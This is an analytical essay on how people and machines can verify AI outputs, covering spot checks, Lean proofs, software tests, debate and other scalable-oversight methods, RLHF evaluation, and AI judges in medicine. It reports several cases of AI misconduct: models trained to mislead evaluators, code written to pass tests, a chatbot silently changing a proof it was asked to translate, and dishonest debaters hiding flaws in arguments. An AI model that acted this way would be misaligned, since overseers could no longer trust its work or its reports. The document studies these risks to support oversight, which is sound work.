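A reader who cannot check everything will check a few claims or read quickly. Hirsch and colleagues asked graduate students to judge sentences against the material the AI agent had worked from, and each sentence took about 10 minutes. At that rate, checking a report with 200 claims would take about 33 hours. The students also had to identify the type of error, so an ordinary check should be faster. But Rasheed and colleagues are probably right that most of the work is tracing which passage supports which claim, not reading.

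Suppose that two of the 200 claims are wrong and the reader checks 10 at random. Even if the reader catches every error in the claims they check, the chance of finding at least one of the two is only about 10%. The reader would have to check 137 claims for a 90% chance of finding at least one error, and 190 of the 200 for a 90% chance of finding both.

Sampling works much better on bad reports. If 40 of the 200 claims are wrong, a check of 10 finds at least one error 90% of the time. A spot check is therefore good at exposing a worthless report, but it is a poor way to establish that a report is safe. Finding 10 correct claims doesn't show that the other 190 can be trusted, because a reader would still get that result about 5% of the time if a quarter of the report's claims were wrong.

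A sensible reader would start with the claims that look surprising or matter most to the decision, rather than choose at random. This helps if the errors look surprising. The wrong dose of a familiar drug might, but a plausible figure from the wrong trial won't. Neither this approach nor random checking can find an omission.

In a report with 200 claims, a reader who carefully checks 10 and catches 80% of the errors among them catches about 4% of the errors in the whole report. Skimming all 200 with the same total effort would be better if it caught 30%. It might do so for errors that contradict what the reader already knows, but it may catch almost none of the claims that misstate their sources, because the reader has to open the source to see the problem. Few studies have directly measured how error detection changes with the length of a report, so nobody can yet give a regulator a reliable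 estimate.

### Making long reports cheaper to check

Developers can reply that long reports need not be plain text with a list of references at the end, because software can present them much better. Linked passages are the strongest support for this reply. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, they saved readers time without much loss of accuracy. If showing the passage cuts a check from two minutes to 20 seconds, a doctor could check 33 citations in 11 minutes instead of over an hour. Eleven minutes is still a long time for one question, but a doctor might spend it on a decision about chemotherapy.

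Software can also look for errors before the reader sees the report. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a method that splits a long medical answer into individual facts and checks each one against the source documents, so that the reader can trace each fact to its source. In AI-Q, Hirsch and colleagues replaced the intermediate notes with extracts copied from the sources. The share of claims that the cited sources supported rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, though this gain could be due to chance. Report quality did not fall, but about 30% of claims still lacked full support.

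These improvements mainly help with claims that a passage can settle, and do little for the comparison between drugs A and B. A reader who sees a convincing passage beside every sentence may be less likely to ask whether the sentences together support the conclusion, though this has not been tested.

A more serious drawback of summaries is that they omit claims the doctor could have checked, and the doctor can't check what is missing. Like the FDA's advice to put the most relevant information first, a one-page summary of the cancer report saves time but leaves the software to choose what the doctor sees. The summary is also a synthesised output, and AI-Q made far more mistakes in summaries of several documents than in extracts from one.

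Structured reports are more promising for revealing omissions. Suppose the cancer report includes a table with one row for each trial and columns for the number of patients, their age, the dose, the comparison and the result. A doctor could see that the drug A trial enrolled younger patients, or that a dose was missing. A list of the trials that the system found and excluded would let a specialist look for trials they know. A blank cell is much easier to notice than a missing sentence, although the table can only expose gaps that its designer anticipated.

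Such a table would contain errors too. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* describes a study in which Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, to answer eight set questions about each of a group of journal articles. Its answers were 86% to 98% accurate. At that accuracy, about 5 to 37 of the 264 cells in a table covering 33 articles would be wrong. Newer models should do better, and the doctor can check each cell against one article, which is less work than checking a paragraph that draws on six.

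None of these features shows how much checking a particular product still requires. Rasheed and colleagues propose a standard for measuring this, covering how many claims have a traceable source, whether the source supports them, whether the report shows conflicting evidence, and how much effort an audit takes. Evaluators could measure audit effort simply by timing qualified readers as they check a sample of real reports. A developer that advertised 33 references per answer would then also have to state how long a doctor needs to check them.

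## When can a machine confirm that an output is correct?

Readers have to check a long report for errors carefully themselves, but a program or a short calculation can check some other outputs for them. The user's diligence and the model's honesty then matter much less. These outputs are the most favourable case for a rule based on verifiability.

### Hard to find, quick to check

On 20 July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim in algebra, was false. The AI model Claude Fable had helped find the counterexample. The conjecture concerns formulas that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length by adding and multiplying. It implies that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere, one can always recover the original list from the new one.

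Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) gives a three-line formula for the counterexample. Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it maps both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. A student can confirm this by hand. Finding the formula was much harder, because 1,299 coefficients had to cancel out at once, and Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed the counterexample with a proof-checking program on the day it was announced (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

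None of these checks depends on how Fable found the formula, so the arithmetic would come out the same even if the model's written reasoning had been unfaithful.

A calculation also solved a puzzle in cryptography. A widely used US standard for digital signatures, adopted in 2000, relies on curves that the National Security Agency (NSA) generated from unexplained numbers called seeds. Some people suspected the NSA of picking the seeds to create a backdoor. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best available explanation had been that an NSA employee derived the seeds from a joke sentence. Anthropic's researchers, using Claude, found that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator whose starting value came from the clock.

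In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes writing a separate program to test this explanation. If the generator starts from 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, its 1,842nd candidate is the published seed of P-256, one of the standard's curves. A seed is 160 bits long, so a wrong explanation would almost never reproduce one by chance.

The calculation does not explain why the NSA published only about half of the valid seeds that the procedure produces, and nobody has a good explanation. The calculation is also not enough to make the case against a backdoor, which needs a further argument. Valsorda reasons that even if the NSA could have chosen any second in 1997–98 and any of the first 16 valid candidates, it would have had only about a billion options. The attack that critics had described could have drawn on roughly a trillion times as many.

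### How a proof checker works

Most mathematical results can't be confirmed by a short calculation and need a proof. A proof checker is a program that checks every step of a proof. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, calls Lean the most popular proof checker among mathematicians. Users write a theorem's statement and its proof in Lean's language. A small part of the program, the kernel, then tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic and from definitions and theorems that Lean has already checked. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof.

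Users don't have to start from nothing, because a shared library called Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

When a machine checks a proof, the proof's length stops being a problem for the reader. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had written a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Reading it at one line per second, without stopping, would take five months. More claims in the cancer report meant more chances to miss an error, but Lean checks every line equally strictly.

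Checking the Fermat proof in Lean requires a powerful computer. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, reports that its author first tried the check on a personal machine, which quickly ran out of memory. The check succeeded after Anthropic lent the author access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Access to computing power can therefore limit verification even when no judgement is involved.

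### What a person still has to read

Lean guarantees that the proof establishes the statement written in Lean, so a person still has to check that this is the statement they care about. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when *a*, *b* and *c* are whole numbers greater than zero and *n* is at least 3. The Xena Project shows a two-line version in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

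If a formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem were false by mistake, the error would become apparent because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If the statement covered only *n* = 4, a case Fermat proved, Lean would accept a correct proof of it, and a careless reader might think Lean had confirmed the whole theorem.

A mathematician who knows Lean can usually spot such problems in a short statement. But the statement depends on definitions, which can be very long. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics. The meaning of the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, in a library that AI generated. In November, the Xena Project's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups.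 A mistake in a definition could affect every later theorem that uses it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support translating mathematics into code but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026 shows why the phrase "checked in Lean" should be used carefully. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three papers that had no Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used. This is only weak evidence that the code helps, since it was a single error and most of the papers had no code. The way Lean works is better evidence, because a step with the wrong sign would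 normally fail the check.

However, the Xena Project found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. A reader who assumed that passing code confirmed the paper's main result would be wrong for about one theorem in eight.

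The written proof can also differ from the one that Lean checked. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked a chatbot to translate a faulty proof about the expression x³ − x² − x + 1 into Lean. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, as setting *x* to 0 shows. The chatbot corrected the mistake without saying so and returned a valid Lean proof. The researchers also found mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In one intermediate step, the Lean version proves a weaker bound than the paper states. They do not claim that the paper is wrong, and the theorem stands either way.

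A proof checker such as Lean confirms the result without confirming the explanation that people read. Independent review in US device law is almost the reverse, because a doctor under the Cures Act can examine the explanation without being able to confirm the result. Lean is the better option for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but anyone who wants to reuse a step from the paper still has to check that step.

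### Errors in the checker

The checker is also software and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of numbers. The proof checker Lean accepted the invalid proof. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel. It also passed a second, independent checker, because the version used was a week out of date and had an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received the report.

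Experts disagree about how much a second checker helps. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a blog post written just after the incident, says its author knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that the main kernel missed. But developers then used AI to search for more bugs in Lean's kernel, and de Moura reports that the second checker caught every one they found. This is decent evidence for using two checkers, provided both are up to date.

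Lean now comes with four additional checkers. One of them, con-leche, has a proof that it never accepts a false theorem, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, cautions that the software used to build con-leche could still contain bugs. Mathematicians used con-leche in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. For an ordinary user who runs several current checkers, misreading the theorem statement is now probably a bigger risk than a faulty checker.

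### What software tests leave out

Programmers usually test their code by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. They rarely prove that it is correct. A proof can cover every possible input, but tests cover only those that somebody thought to include. If the tests for a benefits calculator include only single people, a program that pays every couple nothing could pass them all. The model's honesty also matters more with tests than with a proof, because a model that can see the tests could write code that works only for them.

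METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, measured how often a popular set of automated tests passes code that maintainers would reject. The Decoder reports that four developers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three software projects they help maintain. About half of the changes that passed the tests were not good enough for the maintainers to accept, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions by having them judge human-written changes too.

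Some of the maintainers' objections concerned the quality of the code, which the tests did not measure. In other cases, METR found that the change broke something else or failed at its main task, and the tests had missed the error. The AI agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after criticism. Newer models probably write more acceptable code, but passing the same tests would not show that they do.

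Maintainers also reject changes for reasons that would be hard to put into a test. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) lists pointless or speculative changes, and cases where someone took over a problem that the project had assigned to another contributor. Some maintainers refuse AI-written code on principle, so a rejection doesn't always mean the code is bad.

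Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write a test to confirm one particular change, and that such a test may reject a different solution that works equally well. A test result shows whether the code meets the test, and its value as evidence of correctness depends on who wrote the test and why.

### Uses without a complete specification

A machine can confirm that an output is correct only if somebody has specified what "correct" means. Most of the uses that laws place in higher tiers have no complete specification. For example, a program can confirm that a job applicant has a driving licence, but nobody has written down exactly what makes someone the best applicant. An employer could use a substitute, such as similarity to staff it promoted in the past. A program could then confirm that a ranking follows this rule, even if those promotions were unfair.

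In medicine, a program can check whether the recorded symptoms meet the published criteria for a disease, but not whether the patient has it. Benefits law is closer to a specification because it sets out rates and income limits in detail, but an official may still have to judge whether two people live together as a couple.

A machine can still check parts of these tasks. A simple program can detect when a language model misapplies the label's dosing rule for apixaban, but not when the patient's recorded weight, which the rule uses, is out of date. Suppose that two recommendations in 100 are wrong, one because the model misapplied the rule and one because the recorded weight is old. The program catches only the first, so its detection rate is 50% even though it works as designed.

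Even this partial check saves work, because an expert can compare the programmed rule with the label once, before release, instead of leaving doctors to check the dose for every patient.

### Correct but dangerous

A correct output can still do harm, and misuse often depends on correct outputs. The formula for residual risk leaves out this harm because it counts only the harm from wrong outputs that users fail to notice. A perfect checker would therefore reduce the formula's result to zero even if the model gave a criminal a working method for breaking into a hospital's computers.

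Easy checking may even help attackers. An attacker can test code meant to break into a system by running it on a copy of that system and seeing whether it gets in. A model that fails 99 times out of 100 is therefore still useful, because the attacker can discard the failures automatically.

De Moura writes that AI agents are already very effective at finding vulnerabilities in software, including Lean's kernel. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture had no mathematical value, but it successfully attacked the checker. Defenders can use the same ability, and Lean's developers have used AI to find and fix further bugs. Whether the ability does more good than harm depends on who uses it and how quickly maintainers can fix their software.

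The same problem arises in uses that the AI Act regulates. The Act's rule that two people must verify a face match should prevent some wrongful arrests. But if a government uses face recognition to find people who attended a peaceful protest, correct matches cause the harm.

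## Can AI help people verify what they cannot check alone?

A proof checker can settle whether a theorem follows from its axioms, but no program can settle whether a report recommends the right treatment for a patient's cancer. A doctor who can't spend days checking the report could ask a second AI system to look for mistakes. Scalable oversight researchers study whether this kind of help works.

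A law that lowers a system's tier because users can verify its outputs assumes that someone has found a way to help them verify what they cannot check alone. That assumption is harmless for a drug warning that links to a label, but much harder to justify for a system that draws on more studies than its user will ever read.

Developers also depend on human judgement before release, because they train models partly by rewarding outputs that people rate highly. If people can't tell good reports from bad ones, training can teach the model to write bad ones, and users may miss the resulting errors for the same reason.

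In an encouraging early experiment, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues had people work on difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable language model (*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, 2022). The participants did substantially better than the model alone, and better than they did without it. People may have less to add to newer systems that already outperform them.

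### Is checking easier than producing?

Much of the hope for scalable oversight rests on the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing one. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) gives the example of a sudoku, which can take a long time to solve but almost no time to check. Wei also lists exceptions, such as fact-checking an essay, which can take longer than writing it. Another is diet advice. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether that is good for people.

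Preparation can make checking faster. A teacher with an answer key can mark a hard maths problem in seconds, and a programmer with thorough tests can check code just as quickly. Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. If so, AI will improve fastest on tasks that users can already check, and a growing share of the remaining errors will be in work that they can't.

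In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes the claim that checking a solution is generally easier than producing one. Wentworth thinks people take the idea from a class of mathematical problems called NP, where solutions are easy to verify, roughly by definition. Outside that class, verification can be harder than generation. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop. A commenter on the post gives a simpler example. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but someone who sees only the result would have to factorise it to confirm that it is the product of exactly two primes.

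Paul Christiano, who helped develop several scalable oversight methods, replied that the idea comes more from everyday experience. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. If a program is so convoluted that nobody can tell whether it stops, the recipient can reject it and ask for a clearer one.

Wentworth answered that reviewing papers is easy only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one meant a death sentence. Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write papers either if including an error meant a death sentence.

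Part of the disagreement comes from treating two tasks as one. Confirming that code has a security hole is usually easy once somebody has pointed it out, but confirming that the code has no holes is much harder, because the checker has to search every place an attacker could hide one. Christiano thinks the easier task is the relevant one, since AI systems can point out the holes. Another participant objected that people could keep finding and fixing problems this way forever without gaining a reason to believe that none remain.

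Wentworth also argued that if some flaws are hard to recognise even when someone points them out, people would rarely know they had encountered one. Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take 10 or 100 hours to recognise. In a contest for writing code with hidden flaws, he had found only flaws that laypeople could recognise fairly quickly after an explanation.

A doctor choosing chemotherapy has the harder task of confirming that the report contains no error that would change the treatment. Christiano's suggestion of sending the work back is still useful. A hospital could refuse any report that its doctors can't check within an hour, but it would lose some correct recommendations.

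### Splitting the task and criticising the answer

A person can check a hard output by splitting it into parts they can judge. For the cancer report, they might check what each trial found, whether the trials enrolled similar patients, and whether the recommendation follows if the other parts are right. If a part is still too hard, they can split it again. AI systems can help with the parts. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a version called recursive reward modelling, in which models trained to predict human preferences give feedback to other models, and each generation helps to train a more capable one.

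Splitting a task doesn't remove the problems of long outputs described earlier. Each extra part is another chance to make a mistake, and a list made from the report won't include any trial the report left out.

An AI critic is a model that reads an answer and lists suspected flaws, and a person then decides which are real. This uses the easier task in Christiano's argument. Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that critics helped people notice flaws in summaries, and McAleese and colleagues (2024) found the same for code. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that Saunders's group tested its critics on subtle, misleading errors, but that most research on AI assistance had not.

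A critic is useful only if it finds the important flaws without reporting too many false ones. If it lists 30 suspected flaws in the cancer report and only three are real, the doctor may spend longer checking the list than reading the report. The doctor learns little from an empty list unless someone has measured how often the critic misses flaws.

### Debate before a human judge

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite conclusions and a person decides who is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain how it could work for a large change to a computer program, which would take an expert a long time to review:

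1. One model writes the change, and a second model claims that a particular function gives the wrong result for a certain input.
2. The first model goes through the function step by step to defend it.
3. The second model picks one of those steps and claims that an outside software library doesn't behave as the first model says.
4. The first model cites the library's documentation.
5. The second model replies that the company runs a different version of the library.

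The human judge now only has to look up which version the company runs, because the rest of the program doesn't matter for this dispute. Irving and colleagues proved that, in a mathematical model of debate, a judge with little computing power can settle problems far too complex to solve alone if both debaters play as well as possible.

Experiments have given debate some support. In a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, debates between models that had read a story helped judges who had not read it answer questions about it. The judges' answers were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, because the truth was easier to argue for persuasively. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the results so far as "some positive signs", and note that most of the experiments used language models as judges. Those experiments can't show how well a tired doctor would judge a debate.

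A debate can reach the right answer and still do harm. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that honest debaters may disclose undesirable information while arguing. In a debate over whether a chemical is dangerous, for example, an honest debater might explain how to make it.

### Flawed arguments whose flaws nobody can find

Debate works if the honest debater can find the flaw in a wrong argument. A dishonest debater can prevent this by splitting an easy question into very hard ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the obfuscated arguments problem and report that it emerged without prompting in experiments Barnes described in 2020.

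Suppose a dishonest debater gives an argument with 100 steps, all of which must hold. One step is false, but neither debater can tell which. The honest debater may know the conclusion is wrong, perhaps because a simpler argument contradicts it, but has to pick one step to challenge. The chance of picking the false one is 1%. Otherwise, the judge examines a true step and sides with the dishonest debater.

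One solution, from an earlier paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, is to make debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. This gives up the main advantage of debate, which is that people only have to look at a small part of the argument.

In prover-estimator debate, one model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true, without having to find the false one. The prover then picks a claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and they debate that claim in the same way until they reach one a person can judge. In the example, the estimator could give each of the 100 steps a probability of 99%. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them hold is only about 37%, so the argument no longer supports its conclusion. To restore that support, the prover would have to identify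 steps that deserve more than 99%, which it can't do reliably if it doesn't know which step is false.

This protects the judge from bad arguments, but it also rules out some good ones. Suppose all 100 steps are true, but the estimator can't assign any of them a probability above 99%. The argument fails again, although raising each probability to 99.9% would raise the probability that all the steps are true from 37% to 90%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require a good argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't greatly change the conclusion. An argument that needs only six out of ten independent tests to be right is much more stable than one that needs all 100 steps to be right.

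Under this condition and some assumptions about the problem, they prove that an honest prover can win. They also prove that an honest estimator with a similar amount of computing power can win on average against a dishonest prover, even when the argument is unstable. An earlier version of the main theorem had an error in its definition of stability, which some of the authors found and corrected.

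These are mathematical results, and nobody has shown that doctors judge better with such a debate. But they help explain which cancer reports would be easy to verify. If the recommendation follows from any of several independent trials, a mistake about one of them may not matter. If it depends on a long chain of comparisons, the protocol would reject it even if every step were correct, and the patient might miss a good treatment.

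### How far ahead the supervised system can be

All of these methods become harder as the supervised system gains an advantage over its supervisor. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measures this with Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict who will win. Players with equal ratings each win half the time, while a player 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. Engels treats oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and studies four examples: the party game Mafia, debate, war games, and a game about backdoors in code. In each, a model's rating rises with its general ability, but only within a range. Below that range the model is very bad at the game, and above it extra ability stops helping.

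Engels also examines a chain in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. The benefit depends on how much the game favours the overseer. Suppose the system is 400 points more capable than its overseer, but the game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage, so oversight succeeds half the time. Adding a model halfway between them creates two steps, each of which succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps, each succeeds 85% of the time, but all four succeed only 52% of the time. If the game gives the overseer no advantage, adding the intermediate model lowers the chance of success from 9% to 6%.

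These numbers are invented, but the calculation shows why a regulator can't assume that adding more AI checkers will keep making a system safer. It also means that a detection rate measured on one version of a system may not hold for a more capable successor, even with the same users and checker.

### When training rewards approval

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the developer trains the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If people miss an error and approve the output, training rewards it just as it rewards a correct one. The model can therefore learn to make errors that people miss.

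Suppose people catch 90% of a model's obvious errors and 20% of its subtle ones, and approve everything else. The table shows two possible effects of training.

| Per 100 outputs | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Approved | Detection rate | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 5 | 81 | 76% | 6 |
| Training fixes most obvious errors | 5 | 5 | 94.5 | 55% | 4.5 |
| Training replaces obvious errors with subtle ones | 5 | 20 | 91.5 | 34% | 16.5 |

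Approval rises and the detection rate falls in both cases, so a developer who looks only at approval can't tell them apart. The first system is safer despite the lower detection rate because it makes fewer errors, while the second is as inaccurate as before and its users miss nearly three times as many errors.

Wen and colleagues tested for the second outcome. They trained small language models on two tasks, answering questions about long passages and writing programs, and asked people to judge outputs from before and after training. For the questions, 35 evaluators had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programs, 10 students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

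Training barely made the models more accurate, but people approved more of their outputs afterward. The table shows how often people accepted wrong outputs on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
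| Questions, reward based on judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

For programs, the detection rate fell from about 70% to 52%, even though the evaluators spent slightly more time on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. The later programs were harder to read, so people relied more on tests, and the wrong programs often passed all of them. On the questions, the trained models' made-up evidence was more convincing and their answers contained fewer contradictions.

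Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later found serious problems with the experiment. During training, the software cut the passages so short that in about 86–88% of cases the question-answering model could not have found the answer. The model that gave the rewards was never given the passage. The question-answering model could therefore still learn to sound right, but it had little chance to learn to answer correctly. Chandna and colleagues corrected these faults for the first setting in the table and used a newer model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell.

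Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of Wen's study, and corrected only one of the three settings. In the programming task, the software also cut off about a third of the problems, which may have had a smaller effect. They accept that rewarding approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has happened in commercial products trained on users' feedback. But Wen's figures are probably a poor guide to how much ordinary training lowers detection.

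The faulty experiment does resemble a situation that matters for risk tiers, because its reward came from a judge that had not read the source. If doctors rate cancer reports without opening the studies, and a developer trains a model on those ratings, the developer accidentally creates much the same conditions. The training then rewards the model for writing reports that doctors like and does little to reward it for representing the studies correctly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies a related problem, in which training on people's preferences makes a model agree with them too readily, and examines a way to reduce it.

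When developers know the right answer, rewarding correctness directly works better. Wen and colleagues found that models trained this way misled people far less often. They also tested a method for detecting misleading programs from a model's internal activity. It worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but hardly better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own model.

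Developers can also train models to write answers that are easier to check. In a prover-verifier game, one model writes solutions and a weaker model learns to tell which are correct. The first model earns a reward for correct solutions that the weaker model accepts. Sometimes the first model has to try to get a wrong solution accepted, which teaches the weaker model to resist tricks. Kirchner and colleagues used this method in 2024 to make solutions to maths problems easier for people to follow. The method needs questions with known answers, so it suits school maths better than cancer treatment.

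### AI judges in medicine

Companies already use AI models to check other models' medical writing, because clinicians can't read it all. One vendor's software drafts notes for more than a million appointments a week, according to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), by Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, most of whom work at Johns Hopkins University. The paper reviews the evidence on these AI judges, which grade outputs against written criteria, and reports several serious weaknesses.

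AI judges are bad at noticing missing information. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of notes about medical consultations, identical except for a single error in one note. The error was a removed fact in 298 pairs and an added or changed fact in the other 202. The researchers gave the transcripts and notes to eight kinds of AI judge and measured how often each judge rated the flawed note lower, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 79–94% for added or changed facts, but only 50–63% for removed facts.

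A missing sentence is harder for the judge to catch than an added one because it leaves nothing in the note to compare with the transcript. Telling the judge to look for omissions, or asking it eight times, helped only slightly. Fox and colleagues got better results with judges that first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. The best of these flagged 36.9% of the notes with a missing fact and 6.2% of the intact notes.

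That is an improvement, but not enough for a doctor to rely on. If 100 of 1,000 notes lack an important fact, the judge would correctly flag 37 of them and wrongly flag about 56 others. Of the notes it didn't flag, 7% would still lack an important fact, compared with 10% of all notes before the check. The first eight judges ran without extended reasoning, as cheap commercial ones often do, so better settings might help. Fox works for Composo, a company that runs AI judges.

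People aren't necessarily better at catching errors. In a study cited by Fox and colleagues, doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. Unlike the AI judge, though, the doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors. A doctor and an AI judge may therefore miss different things, which is a reason to use both.

A judge can also recognise degrees of safety and still be useless as a safety filter. Abou Mrad and colleagues report on a study of a paediatric advice system, published in a 2026 journal article by Gershon and others. The judges broadly agreed with doctors when they rated answers on a scale, but when they had to pass or fail each answer, they passed 89% to 100% of those the doctors considered unsafe. *LLMs as Medical Evaluators Show Correlation With Pediatricians*, by Gershon, Ben-Shlomo and colleagues, seems to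 report an earlier stage of the same project. It compared four OpenAI models with three paediatricians on 51 answers. The average correlation between the models' scores and the doctors' ranged from 0.25 to 0.51, where 1 would be perfect. The more advanced models tended to grade more strictly, but the newest ones did not agree best with the doctors.

A high rate of agreement with doctors can hide this kind of failure. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of 100 notes, five of which are unsafe. A judge that misses all five and wrongly flags five others has a detection rate of zero but still agrees with the doctors on 90 notes.

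Using several judges helps less than one might expect, because they can make the same mistakes. Two judges that each catch 80% of errors will together catch 96% if they err independently, but only 80% if they miss the same errors. In the paediatric study, judges agreed with one another more than with the doctors, and panels of different models matched the doctors no better than the best single judge. Abou Mrad and colleagues also cite Mukherjee and others, who argue in a 2026 paper that consensus among language models is not the same as agreement with people. In Epoch AI's test, models preferred their own output to better human work.

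AI judges do much better on some narrow tasks. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, doctors at two Mayo Clinic sites classified 1,285 exchanges in which an AI assistant answered patients' questions about their operations. The AI judge matched the doctors' classifications 93.1% of the time and recognised at least 90% of both the correct and the incorrect answers. *Artificial Authority*, a review of AI judges in health care, describes one that caught mistakes human reviewers had missed, such as a drug that did not belong in an answer about asthma. An AI judge can therefore be good enough to rely on for one task, but its performance there is weak evidence of how well it will do on another.

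Once a developer uses a judge's scores to improve a system, the problem with human approval arises again. Abou Mrad and colleagues imagine an AI scribe that leaves out a doctor's instruction to seek emergency care if the patient's chest pain returns. If the judge doesn't notice and the developer keeps the version with the best scores, later notes may omit such warnings more often. In one study they cite, a model that earned points for each item on a list of good advice learned to delay the crucial instruction, such as calling an ambulance, and make up the points with less important suggestions.

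The choice of judge can also determine which version patients get. Abou Mrad and colleagues found in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* that replacing an expert panel with one AI judge changed which of two texts ranked higher in 41.7% of comparisons.

### The checker's own evidence

A check by the same model doesn't count as verification, just as asking a chatbot whether it is sure doesn't. A check by a different model formally counts, but the user then relies on the checker instead. If doctors can verify the cancer report only with a checker's help, a regulator who lowers the report system's risk tier is trusting a second piece of software that perhaps nobody has examined.

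The doctor depends on the checker most when it finds no problems, because the doctor then has no specific claim to check. If it instead flags a trial result that the report misstates, the doctor can read the trial and see whether the checker is right, however unreliable it is. Relying on a finding of no problems therefore requires evidence of how many errors the checker misses, and that evidence must come from people or records independent of both the checker and the system it checks.

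Such evidence is often missing. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a review of 49 health care studies that used AI judges. In 13 of them, no human expert checked the judges' work, and the others typically used three experts. Better checks are possible. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, a doctor tested the AI evaluator on 200 cases without knowing whether each diagnosis came from an AI system or a person, and agreed with the evaluator in 96.5% of them. A regulator would also want separate results for wrong diagnoses, since overall agreement could hide a failure to catch them.

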